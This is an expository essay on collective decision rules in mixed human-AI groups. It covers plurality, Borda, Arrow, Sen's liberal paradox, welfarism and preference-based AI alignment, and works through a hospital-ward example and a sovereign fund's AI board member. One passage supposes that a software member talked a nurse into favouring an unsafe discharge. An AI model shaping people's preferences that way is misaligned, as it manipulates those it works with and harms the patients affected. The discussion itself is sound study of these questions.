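# Collective decisions in mixed groups of people and AI: how aggregation rules fail ethically and what could replace them

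## How people and machines decide as one group

Collective decision-making is the process by which a group chooses one course of action for all its members. The group may vote by a show of hands, as in a committee, or by secret ballot, as in an election. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, mathematicians and philosophers, studies procedures for turning members' preferences into a single group choice. The Marquis de Condorcet produced some of its founding results in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) began its modern period.

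For most of that history the members were people. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered groups in which some members are machines. They expected people and machines to need to make joint decisions in driving, assistive technology and health care, by consensus or compromise. Their central claim is that a procedure that combines only the members' preferences may select an outcome that breaks an ethical principle or a safety constraint. An ethical principle is a standard of right and wrong that applies to the decision whatever the members want. A safety constraint is a stated limit on physical or operational harm or risk that the decision must respect.

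The paper sets out a problem and a research plan. It doesn't support its claim with an experiment or theorem, and it gives no worked example of a group going wrong in this way. Such an example is easy to build with only five members and three options.

### A machine with a vote

At least one decision-making body already has an AI member. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, on 26 September 2025. The fund presented it as a digital independent director "with voting rights" in *First in the Region* (2025), and Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that its vote would extend to strategic and financial decisions. The attendance table in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, lists SKAI as present at six of seven meetings.

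The fund's managing director for digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, explained the procedure at a government briefing, as BAQ.KZ reported in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Each meeting has three to seven items, and SKAI forms an opinion on each one and votes accordingly. SKAI and the other directors had voted in favour of practically all of them. It is therefore unknown how much SKAI's vote matters in practice, since a vote that agrees with all the others does not change the outcome. Calling SKAI "independent" also requires some caution, because Ospanov said that the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns its underlying language model. The government is also the fund's sole shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

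Whether SKAI may vote at all is in dispute. In January 2026 TASS, in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, reported a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator that an association of minority shareholders had published. The regulator wrote that under the law on joint-stock companies only a natural person can be a director, even at a state-owned company, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. The fund seems to have kept SKAI on the board anyway, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still lists it as one of eight names, alongside a director who arrived in April 2026. The fund's formal statements give SKAI a vote, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Искусственный интеллект как стратегический инструмент* describes the same system as a platform that improves the board's analysis and does not mention a vote.

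Other boards use AI to help the people who vote. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes boards that use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. *AI In The Boardroom*, a briefing by the law firm Fasken, cites a Nasdaq survey of May 2026 in which 10% of respondents used AI for board work and another 46% were exploring, testing or planning it. An AI adviser affects the decision only through a person, who can ignore its output, whereas an AI's vote is counted directly.

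### Five members and three options

Suppose a hospital ward must free a bed, and five members decide how. A member is a person or software agent that casts a ballot in the group. P1, P2 and P3 are people. S1 and S2 are software members, meaning AI systems in the same role, and both are copies of one model. They choose among three options, an option being one of the possible decisions:

- A discharges a patient before the required observation period ends, which breaks a safety constraint.
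- B moves a patient to another ward.
- C postpones an operation.

The patients are third parties: the decision affects them and they cast no ballot.

A ballot is a member's report of its preferences. In this example each ballot ranks the options from best to worst, though other procedures ask for ratings or for a list of acceptable options. The five rankings together form the preference profile:

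| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | C | B |
| S1 | A | C | B |
| S2 | A | C | B |
| P2 | B | A | C |
| P3 | B | A | C |

An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns a preference profile into one collective choice or ranking. *Moral Preferences*, a set of lecture slides by Rossi, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, gives an open-ended list of sixteen. Four of the common ones are enough here.

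Plurality counts first places only. A has three of them, B has two and C has none, so A wins.

The Borda count also uses the lower places on each ballot. An option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. A gets two points each from P1, S1 and S2 and one each from P2 and P3, so it wins with 8. B gets 4 points, two each from P2 and P3. C gets 3, one each from P1, S1 and S2.

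Pairwise majority compares two options at a time by counting how many members rank each above the other. Sometimes no option beats all the others. If three members rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. The ward has no such cycle, because A beats B by three to two and C by five to zero, and C beats B by three to two.

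In approval voting, each member marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking does not show which options a member finds acceptable, so the result depends on how many each member approves. If each member approves its top two, A gets 5 marks, C gets 3 and B gets 2. If P2 and P3 approved only B while the others still approved two options, A and C would tie at 3.

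Under the top-two assumption, all four rules select A, the early discharge, so an unusual choice of rule does not explain the result. The rules differ only on the runner-up, which is B under plurality and Borda and C under pairwise majority and approval. Since A beats each rival head to head, any other rule that always picks such an option when one exists would also choose A.

### What theorists ask of a rule

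One profile is weak evidence for judging a rule, so theorists compare rules by general properties. One such property is anonymity, which means that the result depends only on the ballots and not on who cast them. If P1 and P2 exchanged ballots, A would still win by the same numbers. A rule that gave the head nurse a double vote would not be anonymous. Anonymity also means that S1 and S2 count as two members, even if they are copies of each other.

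Neutrality is the corresponding requirement for options. The rule must count votes for every option in the same way, whatever the option is called. If A had won and every member then swapped A and B on its ballot, B would win with A's old totals. A rule that required a two-thirds majority for any change from current practice would not be neutral, because it would favour current practice before anyone had voted.

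The Pareto principle requires that if every member prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher too. All five members rank A above C, so the group must do the same. Borda and pairwise majority always satisfy the principle. Plurality can violate it near the bottom of the ranking, because two options that nobody ranks first tie at zero even when everyone prefers one to the other. Approval can produce a similar tie when every member approves both options.

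For a choice between two options, Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule that is anonymous and neutral and in which added support always counts in an option's favour. With three or more options, no rule is singled out in this way, and researchers have proposed further properties for choosing among rules. Rossi's slides list several of these, including unanimity, fairness and resistance to strategic voting, with the comment that the list has "No mention of morality or ethics". Each property concerns how the result should depend on the ballots, so none covers information that the ballots leave out, such as the length of an observation period.

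### Why these groups are not small elections

Greene and colleagues wanted to reuse results on voting from social choice theory, but gave several reasons why these do not transfer unchanged. The first is that an election usually has many voters and a few candidates, whereas a group of people and software agents may have few members and a huge set of options. Three options for a ward is already a simplification, because if the ward has twenty patients and each can stay, move or go home, the five members would have to rank 3²⁰ possible plans, or about 3.5 billion.

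The set of options grows so fast because each option is a combination of features, here one for every patient. Voting theory normally treats candidates as having no internal structure, and when people vote on several issues, theorists usually assume the issues are independent. Issues in a ward are seldom independent. For example, a member might want to postpone an operation if the patient stays, but see no reason to postpone it if another ward has room.

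Computer scientists have developed notations for preferences of this kind, so that nobody has to write out the whole ranking. A CP-net (short for conditional preference network) is a compact way to write conditional preferences over options made of several features. Rossi's example is a dinner with a main course, a wine and a fruit, and it takes four statements:

- fish rather than meat;
- with fish, white wine rather than red;
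- with meat, red wine rather than white;
- peaches rather than strawberries.

Each statement assumes that the rest of the dinner stays the same. The best dinner comes from choosing the preferred value of each feature in order: fish, then white wine because the main course is fish, then peaches. Other dinners can be compared by changing one feature at a time to its less preferred value, since each change makes the dinner worse. With peaches, fish and white wine is better than fish and red wine, which is better than meat and red wine, which is better than meat and white wine. The worst dinner is meat with white wine and strawberries.

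Four statements thus order eight dinners, and as features are added, the number of options grows much faster than the number of statements. Ten independent yes-or-no features need ten statements and generate 1,024 options. However, the order does not rank every pair of dinners. Fish with red wine and peaches has the less preferred wine, and fish with white wine and strawberries has the less preferred fruit. No chain of worsening steps leads from either dinner to the other, so the CP-net leaves them incomparable. It does not specify whether the wine matters more than the fruit.

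Such gaps are the third difference that Greene and colleagues named. Voting theory usually assumes that every voter provides a complete ranking. An agent in a mixed group may be indifferent between two options or unable to compare them, and its preferences may reach the system in an imprecise form or not at all. Suppose P2 ranks B above A but leaves out C. If the Borda count awards points only for reported comparisons, B gets one point from that ballot instead of two, and A gets none instead of one. The totals become A 7, B 3 and C 3, so B no longer leads C, although P2 said nothing in favour of C. A designer could fill the gap differently, but any method involves a decision about the result that no member has voted on.

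Computing time also matters, though it rarely does in an election with six candidates. Two years later, *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of technical work on machine ethics, repeated the points about numbers, shared features and missing preferences as challenges still to be resolved.

Greene and colleagues also asked how ethical principles should enter the procedure, for instance as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent, and left the question open. Better notation does not answer it, because the ward has only three options and five complete rankings, which a computer could easily count, and the early discharge still wins.

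## Why a count of preferences cannot detect a wrong

An aggregation rule is a mathematical function, so it always gives the same result for the same preference profile. Two situations with identical ballots therefore end in the same decision, however much they differ otherwise. Most of the case for Greene and colleagues' claim depends on this fact.

### The same ballots on two days

Suppose the hospital requires 24 hours of observation. On Monday, option A would discharge a patient who has had only 18, which would break the safety constraint. On Tuesday, A would discharge a different patient who has completed all 24, which is harmless. The members want a free bed just as much on Tuesday and submit the same five rankings. Under plurality or the Borda count, A wins with the same total on both days, and the ward discharges both patients.

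Changing the rule would not help, because the ballots are the same on both days, and no rule that uses only the ballots can reliably choose A on Tuesday and reject it on Monday. A rule that selected B from these ballots would avoid the breach on Monday, but on Tuesday it would pass over a harmless option that beats both rivals head to head. A lottery would give A the same odds on both days. Ratings from 0 to 100 would add detail, but members could still submit the same ratings on both days.

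This reasoning assumes that the members submit the same ballots on both days. That assumption is the easiest point to attack, since a decent member might notice the missing six hours and rank A lower.

A rule with one more input, the hours of observation, could tell the two days apart. The observation limit is an easy case because a computer only has to compare two numbers. Greene and colleagues give "don't lie" as a harder one. That principle doesn't specify what a machine may or may not do, so the machine would first have to work out which acts of communication count as lying.

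### What neutrality and the Pareto principle add

The obvious repair would violate neutrality between options. Suppose the ward adds a clause barring any option that breaks the observation period. If all five members put A first on Monday, the clause blocks A, but if all five put B first, B wins. The pattern of votes is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of what A and B are, so the rule is no longer neutral. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) called neutrality "a somewhat flattering name for what is after all only an informational restriction".

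Neutrality stops a chair from writing a rule that favours the chair's own proposal, and a ward that gives it up must settle who may write exceptions. Giving it up is not enough, because a non-neutral rule that bars A by name would block the harmless discharge on Tuesday along with the harmful one on Monday. The ward would also need the hours of observation to check each option, and it could then stay neutral among the options that pass.

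The Pareto principle causes a different problem. Suppose the other ward fills up on Monday and B is no longer available. All five members prefer A, the early discharge, to C, so the principle requires the group to prefer A too, even if that breaches a safety constraint.

### The patient has no ballot

"Every member" in the Pareto principle means everyone who votes, and the patient does not vote. Sen noted a milder form of this problem in elections, where the result does not directly represent the preferences of people who don't vote. His example was the low turnout of African Americans, whose interests he thought were inadequately represented in US national politics. The patient's position is worse than an abstainer's because the patient cannot vote.

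The ward could give the patient a ballot. If the patient ranks B first, C second and A last, A and B tie at 3 votes under plurality, but A still wins under Borda with 8 points, against 6 for B and 4 for C. Both rules give the patient's medical risk the same weight as a nurse's wish for an empty bed, because a ranking shows only the order of the options, not how much is at stake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two people. One would find wearing a mask inconvenient, and the other would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. Most people would give the illness more weight, but a vote between the two is a tie. Sen pointed out more generally that voting data provide no direct way to compare one person's well-being with another's. He still thought rough comparisons were often possible. Few people would doubt, for example,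 that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost.

Even a patient with a vote might not report the harm. Sen observed that people who live with lasting deprivation, such as an exploited labourer or a citizen under a brutal regime, may adjust their desires to what seems feasible. A patient who has learned to expect little from hospitals might rank A first.

### Sen's case against welfarism

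These gaps suggest that the group should consider how well off everyone is, not just how they voted. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked whether even that would be enough. He defined welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it, meaning their pleasure or the fulfilment of their desires. Utilitarianism is the version that adds up these utilities, but a welfarist could instead consider only the utility of the worst-off person.

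A welfarist has more information than the ward does. The utilities could include the patient's and show how strongly each person is affected, so a welfarist might well object to the discharge on Monday. Sen complained that welfarists consider other facts only for their effect on utilities, or as a substitute where utility data are missing.

Sen took one example from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had asked about people who enjoy discriminating against others. A welfarist has to weigh that enjoyment by its intensity, just like the pleasure of a meal. Rawls held that such pleasure is wrong in itself. Sen pointed out that the objection to welfarism needs only a much weaker premise. If pleasure in another's deprivation counts for even slightly less than an equally intense pleasure from food, then the source of a pleasure matters, and utilities alone are not enough to judge an outcome.

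His other examples concern work. On one view, exploitation is wrong because people deserve what they have produced. A woman can argue that she is owed equal pay "simply because she is doing the same work as the men there", without having to show that she is less happy than they are. A list of utilities doesn't include who produced what or who does the same work. It reflects whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed only where that changes how they feel or what they want. Sen also listed liberty, and argued elsewhere that it can require giving up the Pareto principle.

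A group can still take preferences into account. Sen considered welfarism an extreme position, and anyone who gives some weight to a fact other than utility rejects it. A ward that counts ballots and also checks the hours of observation has already done so.

Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, defended welfarism against Sen by arguing that principles such as the ban on torture are secondary principles derived from long-run welfare, because consistent respect for them prevents damage to people's attitudes and to social harmony. On this account the observation period is a good rule only because it keeps patients healthy. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) gave welfarism an axiomatic basis in a setting where facts other than welfare can vary between situations. For a welfarist, two situations with the same utilities deserve the same judgement, so the equal treatment that looks like a defect in the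 ward would be correct if nobody's welfare differed.

But the patient's welfare does differ between Monday and Tuesday. The defence applies to judgements based on everyone's welfare, and the ward has only five rankings from people and machines, none from the patient. Ng (1990) also separated "preference welfarism", based on what individuals prefer, from "welfare welfarism", based on their happiness. The ballots are at best a rough and incomplete input to the preference version. A committed welfarist therefore has as much reason as Sen to distrust Monday's result.

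### Arrow's theorem is about consistency

The best-known negative result in social choice theory concerns something else. Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns members' rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking from every possible profile. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C.
- It satisfies the Pareto principle.
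- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This condition is called independence.
- No member is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of at least two members, no rule meets all four conditions. Pairwise majority fails because some profiles produce a cycle. The Borda count fails independence. In the ward example, B leads C by 4 points to 3. If P2 and P3 both move A from second place to last, C gains two points and leads B by 5 to 4, although no member has changed its ranking of B relative to C.

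Pairwise majority voting produces no cycle on the ward's original profile, yet the early discharge (A) still wins. A dictatorship by P1 would also choose A, and it would satisfy Arrow's three conditions other than non-dictatorship on every profile. Consistency concerns only how the group's judgements relate to each other, so a group's judgements can be consistent and still be wrong.

A rule can escape Arrow's theorem and still fail to detect a wrong. Sen reported that measuring how strongly each person prefers an option does not remove the impossibility if one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. Comparing people's levels of well-being does remove it, even if the comparison shows only who is better off. Such comparisons would help the patient if they included the patient, but they would still not reveal a wrong that left everyone's well-being unchanged.

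Sen explained that Arrow's conditions, together with the ban on comparing utilities, entail that a rule effectively ignores what the options are, even though Arrow did not assume neutrality or restrict himself to voting rules. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking therefore suggests that Arrow's theorem may show how hard it is to judge social welfare from preference orderings alone.

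### Would decent members rank A last?

The main objection to the two-day argument is that it assumes indifferent members. People with ordinary moral sense would see that Monday's discharge is wrong and rank it last. Their rankings would then differ between the two days, and the count would reflect the difference.

Suppose each member who objects moves A to the bottom and keeps the other two options in the same order. How many members would have to do this?

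| Members who move A to last place | Plurality: A, B, C | Borda: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0: A wins | 8, 4, 3: A wins |
| P1 | 2, 2, 1: A and B tie | 6, 5, 4: A wins |
| P2 and P3 | 3, 2, 0: A wins | 6, 4, 5: A wins |
| P1 and P2 | 2, 2, 1: A and B tie | 5, 5, 5: all tie |
| P1 and S1 | 1, 2, 2: B and C tie | 4, 6, 5: B wins |
| P1, P2 and P3 | 2, 2, 1: A and B tie | 4, 5, 6: C wins |

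Two objectors are enough to defeat A under either rule if both had ranked it first. If the objectors include P2 and P3, it takes more than two. Any three objectors can defeat A under Borda, but it takes four to guarantee its defeat under plurality, because objections from P2 and P3 don't change any first-place votes. If all three people object, A still ties for first under plurality because the two software members vote for it.

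The order of the other options matters too. If P1 alone objected and put B first instead of C, B would win three to two under plurality and tie with A at 6 points under Borda.

So the objection is partly right. A group with enough conscientious members in the right places will avoid the early discharge, and methods for correcting rankings before the count rely on this. But in that case the members detect the wrong, and the rule only adds up their rankings. One conscientious member among A's three supporters is not always enough. The outcome can also be bad without anyone being bad, since P1 might be decent but not know that the patient has had only 18 hours. Rankings also don't record why a member put an option last. If P1 and S1 rank A last because discharges involve tedious paperwork, the totals are the same as if they had objected to the risk, and they will probably rank A last again on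 Tuesday, when it is harmless.

### Preferences as the basis of AI alignment

P1's ballot could show which option suits P1 or which one P1 judges best for everybody, depending on what question P1 thinks they are answering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this ambiguity as a general problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of values and, where many people are involved, gives the system the goal of satisfying their combined preferences.

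The best-known theoretical argument for combining preferences in this way comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that each person, and the AI system as well, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of a numerical score weighted by the probabilities. Assume also that the people agree on the probabilities, and that the system prefers one prospect to another whenever all of them do. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the system's utility for an outcome x as

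U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the ground that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to turn out to be any of the people.

The weights do not depend on the outcome, and the formula has no separate term for a broken safety limit. If every Uᵢ is the same on Monday and Tuesday, the sum is also the same. Including the patient among the n people would help, but a large enough benefit to the others could still outweigh the harm.

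Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually pool comparisons from many people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count.

Their first objection is that preference data can contain different kinds of preference. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up those answers is reasonable if the aim is immediate enjoyment, but much less so if the aim is a judgement that includes law and morality. If most of the people who label harmful text are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on the majority's labels will probably cause harm. They conclude that preferences are useful evidence about values, but that each system should be aligned with standards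 suited to its role and negotiated among all the stakeholders, rather than with preferences themselves.

"Stakeholders" are a wider group than "voters" and would include the patient. It is less clear how the negotiation would end. Where actual agreement fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and they expect agreement on principles to be easier than agreement on a scale for ranking all consequences. That seems plausible for a 24-hour observation period. When standards are contested, somebody still has to decide what the absent parties would have accepted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the paper as a critical review and a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

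In later work, Li (2026, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*) questions the assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is thereby aligned with values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, much as the two-day case does, that satisfied preferences look the same whether a system respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want. P1's ballot would be the same if P1 had put A first only after S1 talked P1 into it.

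*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have if well informed. It answers five objections, while granting that such theories face significant challenges, and does not concern AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but note that people's values sometimes change through drift or choice, without anyone becoming better informed. In the ward, if P1 hadn't known about the missing six hours, learning about them might be enough to change P1's ballot. If P1 knows and still wants the bed, the informed preference is evidence about P1's welfare, but the patient bears the risk.

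## Why unanimous agreement is not enough

In the ward, the Pareto principle could require a harmful discharge because the patient, who bore the risk, had no vote. Unanimity can mislead even when everyone affected votes. The principle can conflict with people's control over their own private affairs, and it can commit a group to a plan that members support only because they hold opposite beliefs about what will happen.

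### Sen's liberal paradox

A common complaint about majority rule is that it is illiberal. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gave the examples of the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave both to you, even if a nosy majority disagrees. He wrote this idea of liberty down in what he called an "extremely weak form" and combined it with two familiar requirements:

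- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result from every possible preference profile.
- The Pareto principle, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. Whichever of the two options such a person prefers, the group must rank it higher, whatever the others want.

A "result" here means only that the group always has a best option, so its ranking must not run in a circle. Sen showed that no rule meets all three requirements, even without Arrow's independence condition.

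His proof uses a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude finds the book indecent and wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude had to read it.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

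"Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude has the say over that pair. Lewd has the say over "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" for the same reason. The group ranking then follows in three steps:

1. Prude would rather not read, so the group ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd would rather read, so the group ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle the group ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

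Whichever option the group picks, another one ranks above it.

The two pairs in this example share an option, but the proof doesn't require it. Suppose one person ranks four options w, x, y, z and decides the group's ranking of x and y, while another ranks them y, z, w, x and decides the group's ranking of z and w. The group must then put x above y and z above w. Both people also put w above x and y above z, so the group's ranking is circular, with w above x, x above y, y above z and z above w. If two people instead decided the ranking of the same pair, the group would contradict itself whenever they disagreed.

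### Waivers, limits and control over one's own actions

Prude and Lewd each care a good deal about what the other reads. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox arises only with such "nosy" preferences, and Sen himself thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people respecting each other's choices. Neither point helps much in designing a rule, because the rule has to work with whatever ballots members cast. They help even less on a ward, where the members' whole task is to have preferences about what happens to other people.

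Other changes to the set-up don't remove the conflict either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that it reappears under Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and casts doubt on whether restricting the permitted preferences would easily avoid it. The science blog Mapping Ignorance describes a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people understand and describe the same events differently, as a nurse and a software member might well do.

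Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on "nobody reads", Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which Prude likes less than reading it himself, so Prude has a reason to waive his right. If he does, the group ranks "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last, and the ranking no longer forms a circle. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes Gibbard's version of liberty as consistent with both the Pareto principle and unrestricted domain.

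Under this rule, however, Prude, who most objects to the book, ends up reading it without having agreed to anything. The rule treats his ranking as a waiver of his right, but the ranking shows only that he has a reason to waive it. A signed contract, under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, would make the consent real. But Prude would then be tempted not to read it, so someone would have to check that he did.

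Robert Nozick, also in 1974, treated rights as limits on the options. People exercise their rights first, and the group chooses from what remains. Prude declines to read, which removes "Prude reads". Lewd takes the book, which removes "nobody reads". Only "Lewd reads" is left, so there is no cycle, but both people would have preferred "Prude reads". Nozick's approach protects liberty by applying the Pareto principle only to the remaining options. In the ward, a patient's right to the full observation period would remove A, the early discharge. C, the postponed operation, would then beat B by three votes to two, although all five members prefer A to C. Anyone who thinks the patient has this right will accept that result.

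The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces a third approach back to Nozick's remark. Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others developed it from 1981 onwards, using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. On this approach, a right is control over one's own action, whereas Sen defined it as a say over a pair of outcomes. Suppose two colleagues each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. One wants them to match and picks blue, but the other turns up in white. The first would then have preferred white, so on Sen's definition the outcome overrides that person's say, even though nobody interfered with either choice.

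This seems a better description of liberty, but it still conflicts with the Pareto principle. In an example of Gibbard's, Alice loves blue and hates red, and her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each cares even more that the other's house is a colour its owner hates. If both paint freely, Alice's house is blue and Bob's is green, though both would have preferred Alice's to be red and Bob's yellow. The account also leaves open which actions each person controls. For the ward, the natural answer is that patients control whether they leave, so a patient could refuse the discharge however the five members vote. This protects patients, who have no vote, but it doesn't help one who doesn't know that six hours of observation are missing.

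### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

The other problem can arise when nobody's private affairs are involved. Suppose P1 represents the ward and S1, a software member, represents the operating theatre. They consider an agreement to pool their beds for one night. If the night is busy, the ward would get the theatre's recovery beds, and if it is quiet, the theatre would get the ward's beds. P1 thinks the probability of a busy night is 0.9, while S1 assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet night.

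| | Busy night | Quiet night | Expected by that member |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +10 | −15 | +7.5 |
| S1 | −15 | +10 | +7.5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | |

Each member expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 points from the plan. Both prefer it to leaving the beds as they are, so the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer it too, even though the two members together lose 5 points whatever happens.

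The problem remains even if the ward's points and the theatre's points are not comparable and their total means nothing. P1 can expect a gain only if the probability of a busy night is above 0.6, and S1 only if it is below 0.4. No probability satisfies both conditions, so at least one of them is wrong to expect a gain.

Mongin named this pattern spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. All of them want the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund it. In his view, a preference alone gives the organisation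 no reason to act, so it has to look at the citizens' reasons, which conflict.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so fighting is worthwhile to him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both men think it is, so both want to fight. A voting rule can win unanimous support in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each camp believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

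Mongin and Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the agreement is no reason for the group to go ahead with the bridge or the duel, which doesn't prove that either is a bad idea. The bed plan is a clearer case, because the payoffs alone show that the two members cannot both be right to expect a gain.

A person and a software member could easily reach such an agreement. P1 may judge the coming night by how crowded the corridor looked at six o'clock, while S1 computes a forecast from years of admission records. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who started from the same beliefs cannot disagree about a probability if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. P1 and S1 probably didn't start from the same beliefs, and a ballot that ranks the plan first doesn't show what kind of night the voter expects.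 Two nurses might notice the disagreement while talking over the plan, but P1 and S1 can't have that conversation if S1 only submits a ranking.

### Where Harsanyi's theorem needs shared probabilities

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, under which the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. The proof shows why. If two prospects give each member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, and by the Pareto principle the group must be too. The group's value for a prospect therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin decides between two prospects, each member's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities that everyone assigns to the coin. The group's expected utility is averaged in the same way, because the group also maximises expected utility.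 Since this holds for a coin with any bias, the group's value must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

The averaging step works only if everyone agrees on the coin's bias. The bed plan has the list (7.5, 7.5), and so does a guaranteed gift of 7.5 points to each member. Both members are indifferent between the plan and the gift, so the group would have to be indifferent too. But with equal weights, the gift is worth 15 to the group and the plan is worth −5, whatever probability the group assigns to a busy night.

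The conflict is general. Suppose the members and the group all maximise expected utility with their own probabilities, and the members differ in both beliefs and tastes. Mongin proved in 1995 that, under some technical conditions, the Pareto principle for strict preferences leads to a form of dictatorship, in which the group adopts one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a stronger version of the principle, no rule works. Allowing the group and its members more flexible attitudes to uncertainty doesn't seem to help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences and concludes that it is hard to satisfy the principle without ignoring somebody.

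Mongin reports that most people who write about the conflict would keep the group rational and give up the Pareto principle. The "ex post" school gives it up only while the outcome is uncertain. Once the outcome is known, the principle requires nothing in this case, because on either night one member gains from the bed plan and the other loses. The group can therefore add up the utilities and use a probability of its own. The school does not specify how the group should choose that probability.

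### Applying the principle only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues proposed a narrower Pareto condition that applies only to lotteries, which they define as options for which all members assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. The members assign different probabilities to the outcomes of the bed plan, so their agreement on it no longer binds the group.

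This modest condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. For example, if every member gives an event a probability of one half, each is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. The full proof extends this step to other events. With equal weights, the group puts the chance of a busy night at (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 and values the bed plan at −5, so it rejects the plan.

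The condition also sets aside agreements that look harmless. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) describes a computer scientist, Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3 and offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their different beliefs, since Barry expects a gain at any probability above one in six.

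They therefore suggest a different test. A unanimous preference counts if there is at least one belief that all the members could share and still prefer the same option. The start-up passes. The bed plan fails, as does a bet on the price of oil between two people who each have a dollar and disagree about the odds. The test requires only each member's payoff in each state, not the members' actual probabilities, which are harder to observe and easier to misreport. But the shared belief may be one that no member holds or finds plausible. The 2013 paper defends this by arguing that if each member can be wrong, all of them can be. The test also only rules out some unanimous preferences, so a group whose preference fails still needs another way to decide. And it considers only the members' payoffs, so a plan that harmed a patient could pass.

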